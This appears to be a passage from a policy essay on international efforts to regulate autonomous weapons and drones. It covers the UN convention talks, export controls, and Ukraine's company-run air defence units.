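Most states want to turn those elements into binding law. At the UN General Assembly in October, 163 states voted for negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal.

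The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November and gave the experts until the end of 2028 to continue developing the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)). The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The Red Cross seems closer to the truth, because the new mandate does not oblige Russia to change its position. Russia had already told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions (transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

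A binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons would not cover most of the drones that armed groups use today. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, defines such a weapon as one that can select and engage targets without an operator, much as the US Defense Department does. Militias and cartels pilot nearly all of their drones remotely. A drone with final-approach guidance would probably also fall outside the definition, because its pilot chooses the target.

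The definition could still be useful later. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the experts adopted their text that the definition depended on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. So a company could not avoid the rules by calling an armed machine a delivery robot.

**Non-state groups in the draft.** The 2025 draft never explicitly mentions armed groups, but it notes that the laws of war bind "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals", which includes a militia fighting a civil war. Nearly all its practical instructions, such as testing weapons and training operators, are for states. States must also prevent and punish violations by people under their jurisdiction, which would cover a company registered in a country whose government was willing to act.

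The clause most relevant to private armies was a rule against states making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. It was almost certainly deleted in September, when, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed a paragraph that Austria said dealt with manufacturing. He explained that some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia regretted that the new text did not cover transfers or the diversion of weapons to someone other than the intended buyer.

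Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text further in the last round of bargaining, removing its references to design and development and narrowing its coverage from all international law to the laws of war. Those laws apply in armed conflict, so a president who used robots to surround parliament in peacetime would break other laws, but not an instrument with this scope. Gang killings also fall outside it unless the violence is organised and intense enough to count as an armed conflict.

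The UN human rights office argues that a ban would also help against groups that ignore treaties. Before the conference, it warned that without a prohibition, armed groups and criminal organisations could find it increasingly easy to obtain weapons that target people autonomously. Its head, Volker Türk, thinks prohibiting the development of these weapons would be the most effective way to limit their spread, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. This is convincing for sophisticated weapons, which a militia cannot buy or capture if no factory makes them, but less so for a hobby drone running image-recognition software that anyone can download.

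### Export rules and limits built into drones

Two voluntary agreements between supplier countries cover larger drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, covers drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, with the strictest rules for those that can also carry 500 kilograms. The Wassenaar Arrangement extends to smaller drones that can fly out of their operator's sight for at least an hour, or for half an hour in strong wind. Members apply these rules through their own export licences. Many small attack drones fly for less than half an hour and fall below both agreements' thresholds.

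China, which makes most of the world's small drones, belongs to neither agreement. It has controlled exports of some drones and parts since 2023, and in 2024 it banned the export of any civilian drone that the seller knows is for military use. But sellers may not know how a drone will be used, and some may avoid asking.

*Non-state armed groups in the sky*, published by the Danish Institute for International Studies, explains why state restrictions on drones achieve little against armed groups. The same drone can inspect a crop or drop a grenade. Buyers can get one from Amazon, and parts take indirect routes that are hard to trace. Governments find it even harder to stop software from crossing borders. Sanctions and travel bans work best against states, and most militias have little to lose from them. The institute mentions a proposal to control the components most important for weapons,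 but expects that groups would improvise replacements.

In a survey by the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, governments also reported that armed groups get their drones mainly from commercial sources, while advanced military systems remain out of reach for many of them. Export controls on large drones may therefore have done some good, although price and difficulty of use would keep many groups from having them even without the controls.

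Myanmar provides the best evidence that restricting small drones can hurt an armed group. After the army asked China to cut off the resistance's supplies, the price of an agricultural drone roughly doubled and the resistance carried out fewer strikes. But the army's jamming also contributed to the decline, and the resistance kept fighting. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo found that groups there also build and modify their own drones with improvised methods. The restriction depended on a powerful neighbour's cooperation, which many governments could not expect.

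**Identification and flight limits.** American rules require most drones to broadcast an identification number and the position of both the drone and its operator. Some manufacturers program their drones to avoid airports and other sensitive places. DJI, the largest manufacturer, replaced most of its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings in January 2025.

Transmitters that identify a drone help the police find a careless hobbyist, or a company that wants to keep its licence. They do little against people who build drones from parts, who can leave the transmitter out. Modified software can also remove the built-in flight limits from a finished drone, as Russian troops have done with their DJI models. There is no good evidence that either transmitters or flight limits have stopped an organised armed group.

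Export licences cannot stop a militia from getting drones if the government issuing the licences sponsors the militia. The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on armed groups in Darfur in 2004, but the Rapid Support Forces still acquired long-range drones, allegedly through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming them.

The law on states that sponsor armed groups is stricter than its enforcement. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The court did not hold the United States responsible for the Contras' own crimes, because the American government had not controlled their operations closely enough. The United States rejected the judgment. Successful pressure on a sponsor can weaken a militia quickly, since the militia may lose its most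 advanced weapons along with its supplier, but the pressure has to come from a government with leverage over the sponsor.

### Ukraine's private air defence

Ukraine allows companies to defend their premises against Russian drones under an experimental project that the government approved in November 2025. Energy, transport, communications and other companies can form armed groups from their own employees, according to Reuters' *Air defence units of Ukrainian companies start intercepting drones, minister says*. The groups use interceptor drones and automated turrets with heavy machine guns.

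Ukraine's Air Force commands the air defense groups that companies form. Its regional commands choose targets for each group according to the group's weapons and tasks, the Defense Ministry says in Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry*. A company can buy its own weapons or ask to borrow them from military stocks. Kyiv Independent's *'Opening up air defense market'* (2026) reports that the Air Force lends equipment case by case, and only if combat units are not using it. The state can therefore recall some groups' weapons, but it would have to confiscate or buy those that companies own.

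Ukraine's defence minister announced the first successes in March 2026, when one company's air defence group shot down several drones in the Kharkiv region. By late October nearly 100 companies had joined and formed about 50 groups, but only six companies had groups on combat missions. The ministry's count of air targets destroyed by the groups rose from just over 60 in late October to nearly 90 in mid-November, according to UA.News' *Private Air Defense Units in Ukraine Have Destroyed Nearly 90 Air Targets* (2026).

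This is a small contribution to the country's defence. Ukraine's military said it intercepted 150 of the 164 drones Russia launched on the night before the March announcement. The private groups destroyed roughly 60 per cent of that number in about eight months. A few interceptions can still save a factory or a power station, and the number of interceptions should grow as more groups finish training.

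The companies bear a lot of the cost. The drug manufacturer Darnitsa expects to update its defences every three to four months as Russian drones change, according to UNN's *The private air defense system of "Nova Poshta"* (2026). Nobody has settled who would be liable if a private group damaged something or hit the wrong aircraft. The government has published little about how the groups work or who pays for them.

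Ukraine's private groups look unlikely to become private armies in Mann's sense. They guard fixed sites, use short-range weapons, depend on the Air Force for their targets and collect no taxes. Dividing the work among many companies also limits what any one of them could do. Bavaria once set a similar limit by allowing nobody more than one regiment. The risk would rise if companies began to defend whole towns, or if one contractor ran all the other companies' groups.

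The arrangement also requires an air force that can command the companies, which a government as weak as Haiti's cannot provide. It gives the state no control over cartels, because they will not apply for licences. If a faction took over the Air Force's command system, it would also gain authority over the companies, although their employees could still refuse orders.
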